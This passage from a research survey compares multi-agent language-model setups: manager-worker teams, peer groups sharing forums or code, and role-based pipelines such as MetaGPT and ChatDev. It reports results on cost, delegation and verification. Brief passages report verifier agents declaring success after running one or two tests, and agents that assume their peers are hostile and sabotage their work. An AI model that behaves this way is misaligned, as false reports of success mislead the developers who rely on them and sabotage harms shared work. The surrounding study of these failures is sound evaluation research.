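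The separation also depends on the scaffold's tools. *The Orchestrator's Tax* describes a case in which a developer asked a manager to check on its workers. The tool the manager used copied a worker's entire transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, into the manager's context.

A single agent can get some of the benefit of a clean context by restarting. Lyu and colleagues let single agents work on three hard tasks until progress slowed, then either resumed the same session or started a new one every three hours with the existing code and an empty conversation. Testing two generations of the model gave six comparisons. The fresh sessions led over the first hour in all six but finished clearly ahead in only one. A new team given the same code and stopped at the same cost did no better than the fresh sessions.

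Checks by the manager can catch gaps and contradictions that no worker could see. They also keep a run going after a single agent would have stopped. On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol working alone often stopped once its own narrow checks had passed, and a team scored 8.8 points higher on average. Lyu and colleagues then added one sentence to the single agent's prompt, telling it to probe the original program thoroughly before writing code. This raised its average score by 6.7 points and its cost by about 50%, while using the team raised the cost by 275%. The median gains were smaller, at 1.3 points for the added sentence and 4.9 for the team, so a few tasks account for much of the average improvement. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, which checks its work for longer unprompted, the team's advantage fell to 2.8 points and the added sentence did not help.

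Checks miss errors in cases they don't cover. While building a compiler, one manager added a rule that rejected any string followed by a line break, which broke every import statement. It then ran 27 checks, but they missed the error because they all used one-line programs. On TeamBench, a benchmark for teams with a planner, an executor and a verifier, verifiers approved 49% of the submissions that an automatic grader had failed. Anthropic has seen verifiers run one or two tests and declare success, and advises developers to instruct them explicitly to run the full test suite.

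A team can outperform a single agent in very long runs. With budgets of up to 20 hours of agent time, a team ended clearly ahead at equal cost on one of the three hard tasks, rebuilding a tool for viewing differences between files. GPT-5.6 Sol working alone put all 7,728 lines of its program in one file, whereas the team divided its code among 22. Lyu and colleagues treat this as a case study because they ran each setup only once and had instructed the team to divide its work by module. In a control that gave a single agent the same instruction, the instruction accounted for at most a quarter of the team's lead after four hours.

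### Vals AI's experiment with 50 web applications

*Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), by the benchmarking company Vals AI, compared adding workers with raising reasoning effort, which is another way to use extra computation. The company had GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 build 50 complete web applications from written specifications. Each model worked alone and as the manager of a team, at medium and at maximum reasoning effort, which gave eight setups. A manager could run up to five workers at once, and workers could not start workers of their own. Both managers received the same short instruction to split the work into independent parts, delegate each one, and then integrate and verify the result. Single agents and teams had the same task prompt, working environment and grader.

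Other agents tested each application by clicking through it in a browser. The score is the share of tests passed, averaged over the 50 applications. Each setup ran once.

| Model and effort | Single agent | Team | Difference in points (95% interval) | Mean cost per application, single → team | Median minutes, single → team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | +7.3 (+2.3 to +12.4) | $1.22 → $3.07 | 12.4 → 11.9 |
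| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | +1.4 (−1.7 to +4.5) | $4.82 → $8.54 | 38.4 → 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | −0.3 (−3.2 to +2.5) | $4.08 → $9.10 | 20.3 → 26.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | +3.4 (−1.4 to +8.3) | $23.77 → $122 | 74.7 → 174.1 |

Only the gain for Sol at medium effort was statistically significant, with p = 0.005 in a paired t-test, which compares the two scores on each application. Running four tests raises the chance of a false positive, but this result would pass the stricter threshold of 0.0125 under a standard correction. The other three p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.81. Those results are compatible with no effect, but they don't exclude a useful one, since the interval for Opus at maximum effort extends to a gain of 8.3 points.

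Teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as single agents at the same effort. Most of the extra money went on cached input, which is text that a model has already processed and receives again at a discount. Each worker has its own copy of the specification and its own working history, and the scaffold resends both with every model call. At maximum effort, Opus's workers read a median of 224 million cached tokens per application, compared with 17 million for their manager and 55 million for the single agent.

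Because the costs differ, it is unclear whether organisation produced Sol's gain. Sol working alone at maximum effort scored 89.0%, compared with 84.9% for the medium-effort team, but it cost 1.6 times as much and took about three times as long. Under the PACE rule, a more expensive baseline cannot rule out a gain from coordination, and the medium-effort single agent cost too little to establish one. Only the comparison for Opus at medium effort has a clear result under this rule, because the single agent scored slightly higher than the team at less than half the cost. Even there, the interval does not exclude a small gain.

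Both managers had the same instruction and a topology fixed by Vals AI, but each model decided much of how to organise its team. Sol's manager divided the application among parallel workers within the first few minutes and tested the result itself. Opus's manager usually began by writing a shared contract that set out how the parts would fit together, then delegated to successive waves of builders or testers. This difference probably explains why Sol's teams were faster than a single agent, while Opus's took up to 2.3 times as long as one.

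How much a model delegates can also vary by task. When Lyu and colleagues tested Opus 5.5 on ten ProgramBench tasks, the manager started 4 to 13 workers on four tasks. The team beat the single agent by 12.6 to 18.6 points on three of these, and both scored above 99% on the fourth. On the remaining six tasks, the manager started at most two workers, and the team and the single agent scored within 2 points of each other. Each setup ran only once per task, but the three large gaps are well above the usual variation between runs. The team's average lead over all ten tasks was 4.7 points, which hides the larger leads on the tasks where delegation may matter most.

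### Training a manager to delegate

A manager's behaviour can come from training as well as from its prompt. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, predicted in 2025 that training models to delegate would replace hand-written rules like those in Research. It compared such rules to the phrase "let's think step by step", which users added to prompts until developers made it unnecessary by training models to reason.

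One example is Agent Swarm, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI introduced in its technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Its manager decides for itself how to divide a task and what workers to create. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* page, the system can use up to 100 workers and 1,500 coordinated steps. The later Kimi K2.6 raised these limits to 300 and 4,000. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), found no other company in its sample that had publicly disclosed training a manager to do this. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also let a model delegate, but the survey treats their documentation only as evidence that the feature exists, because it does not describe how the companies trained the models.

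Moonshot used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the choices that earned high rewards more likely. Creating a worker is one of the manager's possible actions, so training can change when it delegates and what it asks for. Moonshot updated only the manager and kept the workers frozen. Training both at once would make it hard to tell whether a wrong final answer came from the manager dividing the task badly or from a worker doing its part badly.

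Rewarding correct answers alone can lead to *serial collapse*, in which the manager does everything itself even though it has workers available. Feedback from workers arrives late and is unreliable early in training, so working alone can look like the safer choice. Moonshot therefore adds two temporary rewards:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf.

Here r_perf measures success on the task and r_parallel rewards the manager for creating workers. By itself, r_parallel would encourage the manager to create useless workers, a failure known as *spurious parallelism*. r_finish counters this by rewarding completed subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the manager is rewarded only for solving the task.

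Moonshot also measures the length of a run in *critical steps*, which count only the slowest worker at each stage:

critical steps = Σₜ [S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t)].

S_main(t) is the number of steps the manager takes in stage t, and S_sub,i(t) is the number taken by worker i. Suppose the manager takes one step and delegates 30 steps of work. Splitting the work evenly among three workers gives 1 + 10 = 11 critical steps. If one worker gets 28 steps and the others get one each, there are 29 critical steps, nearly as many as the 31 needed if one worker did everything. A limit on critical steps therefore favours dividing work evenly rather than simply adding workers.

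According to Moonshot AI's model card, Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6% on BrowseComp as a plain single agent and 78.4% as a swarm. A single agent that clears old material when its context window fills up scored 74.9%, which cuts the swarm's advantage from 17.8 points to 3.5. The systems did not have matched budgets. On WideSearch, a test of collecting many facts, the single agent scored 72.7% and the swarm scored 79.0%. None of these results compares a trained manager with an untrained one, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from learning to delegate.

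Training a model to run many workers does not guarantee that it will use them well. *SwarmBench* (2026) measured how many workers different managers ran at once and how much time this saved. Kimi K2.5 ran the most, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran slightly fewer and saved at least as much time. *SwarmBench* concludes that the structure of the work matters more than the number of simultaneous workers, because a poor structure leaves workers waiting or repeating one another's work.

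A prompted team may under-elicit the model, scoring below what the model could achieve with better delegation. In the clearest case, the manager never delegates. Lyu and colleagues gave three models in Claude Code the same sentence permitting them to use workers. Opus 5.5 delegated on hard tasks, but Grok 4.6 and MiniMax-M3 never did on the two tasks tested, so a "team" score for either would be a second single-agent score. An evaluator can detect this by logging how many workers each run creates, and can then try a prompt that requires delegation.

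Poor delegation is harder to recognise, because the logs will show plenty of workers and the low score may look like the model's limit. Vals AI prompted the manager to delegate, but a prompt like that may not give it the judgement about when and how to delegate that Moonshot tried to train. A developer that has trained its model to manage workers in a particular scaffold may also get better performance with that scaffold than an outside evaluator would with a generic one. Other people can further train models with public weights, such as Kimi K2.5, to manage workers after release, so an evaluator who relies on prompts alone may be testing a weaker manager than some users will eventually have.

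## Agents working as equals

A manager-worker team's score depends on how well its manager divides the work. A peer team has no manager, so its agents must decide among themselves who does what, either in a shared conversation or through a shared workspace such as a codebase or an online forum.

### A shared conversation

AutoGen, an open-source framework that researchers at Microsoft and several universities introduced in 2023, is a well-known example of the conversational form. Its basic unit is the *conversable agent*, a program that can receive messages and reply to them. The replies may come from a language model, a tool that runs code, or a person, and a developer can put any mix of these agents in one group chat.

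A group chat repeats three steps. A rule picks the next speaker, that agent reads the transcript and writes a message, and the scaffold sends the message to the other agents. Suppose three agents are listing board members. One posts the directors of ten companies, another notices that a director resigned in March, and the third corrects the list and moves on to the next ten companies. Every agent sees every correction, whereas a manager might leave one out of a worker's brief. But only one agent speaks at a time and all three context windows fill with the same text, so the group loses much of the parallel work and separation of contexts that can help a manager-worker team.

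The rule for choosing the next speaker determines how equal the agents are. AutoGen's options include a fixed rotation, a random choice, and a choice by a person or by a language model that reads the transcript and a description of each agent. Under rotation, every agent gets the same number of turns. A model that chooses the speaker can call on the coder five times in a row and never call on the critic, so it does most of a manager's job by deciding who works and in what order. Magentic-One's manager also picks the next helper after every step. The main difference is that it writes the helper's instructions too.

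Conversations also become expensive as groups grow. If n agents each speak R times, the transcript ends up with nR messages. Each speaker reads all the earlier ones, so the agents together read

0 + 1 + … + (nR − 1) = nR(nR − 1)/2 messages.

If agents take turns and each rereads all earlier messages before writing, three agents with four turns each write 12 messages and read 66. Ten agents with four turns each write 40 and read 780. At 200 tokens per message, the ten agents read 156,000 tokens and write 8,000.

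Very large groups communicate much more sparsely. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), 936 research agents shared a preprint server and a chat workspace for twelve weeks. Connecting every agent to every other would have created 875,160 one-way channels, but the agents exchanged around 9,500 messages, or about ten each, in 229 chat rooms that they set up themselves.

### A shared workspace

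Agents in a shared workspace communicate mainly through the changes they make to it. An agent might claim a task from a list of open ones, do the work in a private copy of the files, and merge the result into the common version. It reads other agents' work only when it needs to.

Without a manager, agents can claim the same task. If n agents each pick one of m tasks at random, the expected number of different tasks they cover is

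m[1 − (1 − 1/m)ⁿ].

Ten agents choosing independently and at random among 20 tasks would cover about eight, so two agents' work would be duplicated. Copies of one model can do worse than this because they tend to make the same choice. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a run in which 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch (a separate line of work on the code). In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded the system with requests, and in one run it accepted only 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

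Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried equal agents on large codebases and then abandoned the design, as Wilson Lin wrote on the company's blog in January 2026. The agents coordinated through a shared file, with a lock that let only one of them claim a task at a time. Some agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, which slowed 20 agents to the output of two or three. Cursor then removed the lock and rejected an agent's update only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a whole problem.

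Cursor replaced this design with a hierarchy in which planners explore the code and create tasks, workers complete the tasks without coordinating with one another, and a judge decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Lin's post describes engineering experience, not a controlled comparison, so it can't establish how much of the improvement came from the hierarchy. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, cite the post as an example of how developers now rely on experience and adjust designs by hand between runs.

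Shared workspaces suit formal mathematics better, because a computer can check each contribution. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) presents a platform where AI agents contribute machine-checked proofs towards a common goal. Agents can build on one another's results without trusting whoever wrote them, since the proof checker has already accepted them. Dozens of agents used Prove2Me to write the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic published in September 2026. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents with general tools and a shared database reproduced a formal proof of the theorem. These projects show that a workspace can support a very large team on a suitable task, but they do not show how much a smaller team would have achieved with the same budget.

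The structure of a task limits what extra agents can add. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language model teams as distributed systems*, found that teams of language models follow classical laws of distributed computing as they grow. The best-known law of this kind is Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work can run in parallel, n agents finish the whole job faster by a factor of at most

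1 / [(1 − p) + p/n].

If 90% of a task can be done in parallel, Amdahl's law limits ten agents to 5.3 times the speed of one, and 1,000 agents to 9.9 times. Real teams gain less because the law leaves out the time spent on messages and collisions.

### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

Searching code for security flaws is easy to divide among agents because if one misses a flaw, the others' work is unaffected. Anthropic used this task to compare agents working alone with agents sharing a forum. It gave 45 agents the same prompt to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all could post to the forum and review one another's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided whether each submission was new and valid.

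In the comparison arm, independent agents searched in parallel, each in a section of code assigned by Anthropic. The table shows the results for Claude Mythos Preview.

| | Independent agents | Agents with a forum |
|---|---|---|
| Where they searched | Assigned sections of each project's core code | Anywhere in the 15 projects |
| Tokens | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Flaws found | 21 | 266 |
| Flaws per million tokens | 3.2 | 9.9 |

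The group with the forum found about three times as many flaws per token, but much of this advantage may come from its freedom to choose where to look. Roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core code, and the independent agents were confined to that code. Counting only flaws in the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. The token totals cover only text that the models generated. Agents on a forum also have to read each other's posts, so counting the text they read would probably raise the group's token use relative to that of the independent agents.

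A third arm, with 45 agents free to search anywhere but unable to communicate, would separate the effect of the forum from that of free choice. Such agents might all pick the same promising files, in which case the forum would help by spreading them out. Anthropic did see signs of useful coordination, as the agents on the forum built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. It predicts that such coordination will eventually beat uncoordinated search.

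An evaluator estimating the upper limit of capability should count the results of both arrangements, since each found flaws that the other missed. Twelve flaws appeared in both sets of results, the independent agents found nine that the larger group did not, and the combined total was 275. Even this total is not an upper limit, because the group was still finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate when the run ended.

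The result also depended heavily on the model. A group of Claude Opus 4.8 agents with the same forum and instructions as the Mythos Preview group found 41 flaws. An evaluator could not have predicted the stronger model's result by testing the arrangement on the weaker one.

### When one agent's work depends on another's

Anthropic next had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy browser game. The agents had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. Anthropic tested five models with three prompts. One prompt told the agents to form teams, another prescribed the types of team, such as core programming and play-testing, and the third appointed one agent as chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it.

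The prompts made little difference, and every game was bad. This is weak evidence that organisation doesn't matter, because a test that every group fails can't be used to tell which group is better. The models did differ in how they coordinated. Anthropic measured this by the share of *pull requests*, or proposed changes to the common code, that the agents merged, and by how much the agents worked on the same files.

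The second measure, *code sharing*, works as follows. If an agent wrote a fraction p_f of file f, other agents wrote 1 − p_f of it. The agent's score is the average of these other-agent shares, weighted by its own:

code sharing = Σ_f p_f(1 − p_f) / Σ_f p_f.

An agent that works only on its own files scores zero, while one that writes all of one file and 20% of another scores (0 + 0.16)/1.2, or about 0.13.

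Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on common files but merged few of their changes. In groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests and closed only a small number, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. The share they merged also fell steeply as groups grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing. Whether agents in a flat group collaborate or work separately may therefore depend on the model, even when the instructions are identical.

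Peers can also fail to pool their information. In a *hidden-profile* test, the facts every group member has favour the wrong choice, and facts that only one member has favour the right one. Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model in which four agents discussed a decision, such as whom to hire, and then voted. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from choosing at random between the two options. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

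Anthropic compares this to human groups, whose members often fail to mention what only they know, or drop it once the others agree. The result is a reason for evaluators to give one agent all the evidence when it fits in a single context window, because a flat group could make a model look incapable of a decision that it gets right alone.

Coordination is harder still when peers have different aims. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated groups in which each user had a separate agent and the agents shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four environments, the groups did worse than one agent serving everyone. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped when agents shared a budget. For the food orders, blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than rerunning the task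 did.

Anthropic produced a sharper conflict by instructing three agents to each rewrite the same program in a different language, without telling them about one another. The agents assumed the others were hostile and sabotaged their work. Mythos 5 agents eventually agreed to a truce in 98% of runs, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement.

### Premature convergence

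A group of equals can also settle on one idea before exploring the alternatives, a problem called *premature convergence*. The agents then keep refining an approach that may never succeed.

One cause is that copies of a model start out alike. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another. Ten such agents may provide little more variety than two or three.

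Communication can narrow the range further. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports on an experiment in which agents chose between two meaningless options and came to agree without any reward for it. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, 2026) found that interaction can magnify the biases of individual models, create new ones or override individual preferences. These effects changed nonlinearly with the number of agents, so results from a pilot with five agents may not hold for a group of fifty.

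Lattimer and colleagues, at Northeastern and Stanford universities, studied premature convergence for the Agent Sciences Research Initiative. They describe a system as stuck in an *idea basin* when it settles into one line of reasoning and stays there. Agents that collaborate on a mathematical proof can check and correct one another's work, but they tend to converge on the same idea, whereas they may try different ideas if they work independently.

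Lattimer and colleagues propose a *phased organisation*, in which agents explore alternative lines of reasoning and a team checks each promising answer. The agents can pursue different approaches and still collaborate on checking, where a second opinion is useful. The researchers tested it with GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics.

| Arrangement | Solve rate | Equivalent number of problems out of 23 |
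|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 35% | 8 |
| Team of four | 57% | 13 |
| Phased organisation | 78% | 18 |

The sample is small, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is probably not luck. If each arrangement had one scored result per problem, chance alone would produce a gap that large at most 4% of the time under an exact McNemar test, a standard test for paired results, however the solved problems overlapped. The steps in between are less certain. Even if the team of four solved every problem the independent agents did plus five more, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. The same is true of the step from the team to the phased organisation.

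The solve rates alone do not show how much of the gain came from organisation. Exploring alternatives and checking each promising answer both take model calls, and independent agents with the same number of tokens could have made more attempts. Even so, an evaluator who tested only independent agents would have reported 35% for a model that can reach 78%.

*Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) found that separate runs of the same research agent often levelled off at very different scores, and that the gaps persisted even after much more computation. To address this, its method periodically copies the agent into several parallel runs. Each copy keeps the accumulated files but starts with an empty conversation, and after a fixed period only the highest-scoring copy continues. Across 13 long research and engineering tasks, with computation held equal, this method scored 66.0% higher than a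 single run and 44.4% higher than the best of several independent runs. These are relative gains in a normalised score, so a 66.0% gain would raise a score of 0.50 to 0.83.

The parallel copies in *Fork-and-Flush* never read one another's work. Fresh contexts and repeated selection can therefore help an agent that is stuck on one set of similar ideas to move on, even without communication between copies, if the scaffold can score intermediate results.

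Another way to preserve variety is to group candidate solutions by their underlying idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), which presents a multi-agent system for research in mathematics and theoretical computer science, notes that variants of a popular idea can crowd out a rarer one before any agent explores it in depth. Developing each group separately and comparing them later would protect the rarer idea. Preliminary runs suggest this can work, but they were not systematic.

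### When sharing helps

Convergence is useful when the group converges on something that works. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) had agents with no assigned roles communicate through a shared directory. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team of k agents solved as many tasks as 4k independent agents, where a task counted as solved if any one of them succeeded. The advantage grew with team size. Teams also reliably solved a task that no single agent could solve. A team needed a quarter as many agents to match the independent group, but not necessarily a quarter as many tokens, since team members also use tokens to read one another's files.

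Teams of four communicating agents also beat the best of four independent agents on two optimisation tasks. When packing irregular shapes into a small area, the team scored 0.922 and the best independent agent scored 0.893. When shrinking a program that recognises handwritten digits, the team got it down to 1,957 bytes while keeping 99.4% accuracy. The best independent agent reached 3,160 bytes, and the best human solution was 2,461 bytes.

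In both tasks, an agent can immediately measure whether a change helped, so the others can safely copy an improvement and build on it. Park and colleagues warn that independent agents may do better when computation is limited or there is no clear measure of progress. That would help to explain why a hidden-profile discussion goes wrong. The agents get no feedback before they vote, so they have no sign that their consensus is mistaken.

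The best size for a group of peers can also depend on the task. In ProgramLab, another of their experiments, Lattimer and colleagues had the same ten agents work either as one group or as separate teams. The better structure scored up to 13 points higher, and which one was better varied by task. They relate this to *contingency theory*, the view in management research that no single structure suits every organisation. The best structure may vary because one group can spread a discovery to all ten agents, while separate teams are freer to pursue different ideas. The number of agents cannot explain the difference in scores, since it was the same in both structures, but the structures may have used different numbers of tokens. An evaluator who chose one structure for every task could understate the model's score by up to 13 points on some of them.

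## Fixed roles and procedures

In a role-based arrangement, the developer gives each agent a speciality and a place in a procedure before the run starts. Two systems from 2023, MetaGPT and ChatDev, popularised the idea by imitating software companies.

### MetaGPT's production line

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) defines five roles that work in sequence. If a user asks for Gomoku, a board game in which players try to place five stones in a row, a run goes roughly as follows.

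1. The product manager, which can search the web, writes a requirements document. It contains user stories, such as "a player can undo a move", and a list of requirements.
2. The architect turns the requirements into a design, with a list of files, the data structures, the interfaces between modules and a diagram of the order in which they interact.
3. The project manager divides the design into tasks.
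4. The engineer writes the code, then writes and runs unit tests. If a test fails, the engineer checks the code against the requirements and the design, and tries again up to three times.
5. The quality-assurance engineer writes test cases for the finished program.

The agents communicate by publishing documents in a shared *message pool* instead of holding conversations. Each agent subscribes to the kinds of document its role needs, so the architect receives the requirements but can ignore test reports. An agent starts work once every document it depends on has appeared. The pool could connect every agent to every other, but the subscriptions reduce the topology to nearly a line.

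Hong and colleagues gave each document a fixed format because agents distort details as they retell them in free text, and because role-playing models wasted messages on greetings and small talk.

### ChatDev's paired conversations

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also gives agents company roles, such as chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester, but has them talk in pairs. It splits development into five subtasks across design, coding and testing. In each, an instructor and an assistant exchange messages until they agree on a solution or reach the limit of ten rounds. When reviewing a Gomoku program, for example, the reviewer might point out that it never checks diagonals. The programmer would then fix this and the reviewer would look again.

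Only the agreed solution passes to the next phase, so later pairs never see the earlier conversation. Within a pair, the assistant can ask the instructor for details before answering, such as the exact name of a software library. MetaGPT's engineer agent has no such conversation in which to clarify an ambiguous requirement.

The 2023 scores are now only of historical interest. MetaGPT with GPT-4 achieved the best results at the time on two sets of short programming exercises, solving 85.9% of HumanEval and 87.7% of MBPP. The MetaGPT and ChatDev papers reported opposite results about which system was better. On seven software projects, Hong and colleagues rated MetaGPT's programs 3.75 out of 4 for running correctly and ChatDev's 2.25. Using GPT-3.5 and a different set of tasks, Qian and colleagues found that 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's. ChatDev also beat GPT-Engineer,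 a single-agent system, but used 3.2 times as many tokens.

### What a role changes

Giving an agent a role can change four things:

- its *persona*, meaning the part of the prompt that tells the model who it is and what to pay attention to;
- its tools;
- its visible context, meaning which documents and messages it can read;
- its place in the procedure, meaning when it acts and what happens to its output.

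An *ablation* removes one component of a system and measures the effect. Hong and colleagues removed whole roles from MetaGPT. Code written by the engineer alone scored 1.0 out of 4 for running correctly. Adding a product manager, an architect and a project manager raised the score to 4.0 and increased the cost by about half. But the ablation covered only two tasks, and removing a role takes away a persona, a document and a step together, so the results can't show which of them mattered.

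Qian and colleagues tested the effect of personas by deleting the role descriptions from every agent's prompt while keeping the sequence of conversations intact. The share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%. An overall quality score, which multiplies measures of completeness, ability to run and fit to the request, fell from 0.395 to 0.221. This was the largest drop in any of their ablations.

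The dialogues suggest why. A programmer assigned a preference for graphical interfaces built them, but without that preference it wrote command-line programs. A reviewer described as careful about bugs was more likely to find them. These personas contained instructions about the work, which a developer could also put in a single agent's prompt. Lyu and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol is consistent with this explanation, since one added sentence gave a single agent much of a team's average gain.

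Qian and colleagues stopped ChatDev after each phase and measured the quality of its code. Quality was 0.251 after the first draft, 0.369 after a step that completed unfinished parts, 0.372 after review and 0.395 after testing. Completing the code therefore produced most of the gain, while discussion with a reviewer added almost nothing. Each phase also adds model calls, so the fair baseline would be a single agent that keeps revising its program until it has used the same number of tokens.

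In MetaGPT, letting the engineer agent run its code raised scores by 4.2 points on HumanEval and 5.4 points on MBPP. On the larger projects, it cut the average number of manual corrections from 2.25 to 0.83 but used 27% more tokens. This is evidence that running code helps, which a single agent can also do.

Neither paper isolated the effect of visible context. An evaluator could do so by letting a reviewer read the programmer's whole conversation in one condition and only the finished code in another, while keeping the prompt, tools and procedure the same.

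### Where procedures break

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined logs from seven multi-agent frameworks, including MetaGPT and ChatDev. They developed a taxonomy of 14 failure modes by closely analysing 150 logs, then used a language model to label more than 1,600 logs. The table gives each mode's share of the failures they recorded.

| Category | Failure modes |
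|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Repeating a step (15.7%); not recognising when to stop (12.4%); disobeying the task specification (11.8%); losing conversation history (2.8%); disobeying the role specification (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Acting differently from one's stated reasoning (13.2%); drifting from the task (7.4%); failing to ask for clarification (6.8%); restarting the conversation (2.2%); ignoring another agent's input (1.9%); withholding information (0.9%) |
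| Verification (24%) | Incorrect verification (9.1%); missing or incomplete verification (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) |

Agents rarely stepped outside their roles. The most common failures, such as repeating a step or not recognising when to stop, can also happen to an agent working alone, so the table doesn't measure how much organisation reduces performance.

Fixed procedures are especially vulnerable to weak verification, because each stage tends to treat the previous stage's output as correct. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline that produced a confident probability even though no later stage had checked whether the evidence from the early stages had any substance. Cemri and colleagues found that ChatDev could approve a chess program that compiled but had errors that would have shown up in a game.

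*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to newer models on investigation tasks. Incorrect verification appeared in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. The rates were 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. Part of the gap follows from the definition, because approving a wrong final answer counts as incorrect verification. The agents often failed to catch their mistakes, but these figures don't measure how many runs a better verifier would have saved.

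Cemri and colleagues found that, of the two simulated software companies, MetaGPT had fewer failures of design and misalignment than ChatDev but more failures of verification. This fits how they are built, since MetaGPT's structured documents leave less room for misunderstanding, while ChatDev devotes more of its procedure to review and testing.

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev, which solved 25.0% of a set of 32 programming tasks. Rewriting the role prompts, for example so that only the senior agent in a pair could end a conversation, raised this to 34.4%. A new topology, which looped work back for revision until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that every review comment was resolved, reached 40.6%. The three versions solved 8, 11 and 13 tasks, so chance could explain the differences, and the loop also allowed more model calls.

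Formatting errors can cause failures that have little to do with the task. AgentVerse, another role-based framework, first has a model recruit a team of experts in a prescribed text format. *MASLab* (2025) ran it with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that formatting errors caused 53% of its failures on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, and 57% on MATH, a set of competition problems. These failures are spurious in METR's sense, meaning that an evaluator can remove them by correcting the scaffold.

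*MAESTRO* (2026) found that different language models acting as judges could disagree about why a run had failed, even when given the same inputs and definitions. The percentages in the taxonomy may therefore depend on which model labelled the failures.

### Three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks

The 2023 ablations used models that are now obsolete. Starace's GAIA study, published in June 2026, used newer ones. Starace registered the hypotheses and methods before the experiment, which tested five models and three scaffolds on 139 questions at two levels of difficulty, with three attempts at each question.

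- The simple loop, known as ReAct, is an ordinary single agent.
- In *planner-actor-rater*, a planner without tools writes a short plan, an actor carries it out, and a rater either accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason. The planner can then revise the plan.
- In *planner-then-executor*, the model writes one detailed plan without using tools. The scaffold then puts this plan in a fresh prompt, and the same model carries it out.

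The table shows accuracy on the harder questions. It excludes runs affected by a software fault, except in the last column, which counts them as wrong.

| Model | Simple loop | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap between best and worst | Gap with faulty runs counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 25% | 26 points | 20 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 | 10 |
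| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 | 6 |

On the easier questions, again excluding faulty runs, the gaps were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet, 3 for Opus, 6 for Gemini and 4 for GPT-5.5.

The gap is the highest of three scores minus the lowest, so noise alone will make it positive. Judging by the width of Starace's confidence intervals, three equally good scaffolds would show a gap of about 4 points from noise for GPT-5.5 on the harder questions. The observed gap of 6 points is therefore weak evidence of any difference, and no pair of scaffolds differed significantly for that model. The gaps of more than 20 points are far too large for noise to explain.

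Within the Claude family, Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds held on the easier questions but failed on the harder ones. This may be because Opus had little room to improve on the easy questions, which it answered correctly at least 80% of the time under every scaffold, or because a poor scaffold wastes more of a strong model's ability when the task is hard. The data can't separate these explanations. GPT-5.5 had the highest score with the simple loop and gained little from structure, which resembles the capability ceiling Kim and colleagues report for teams.

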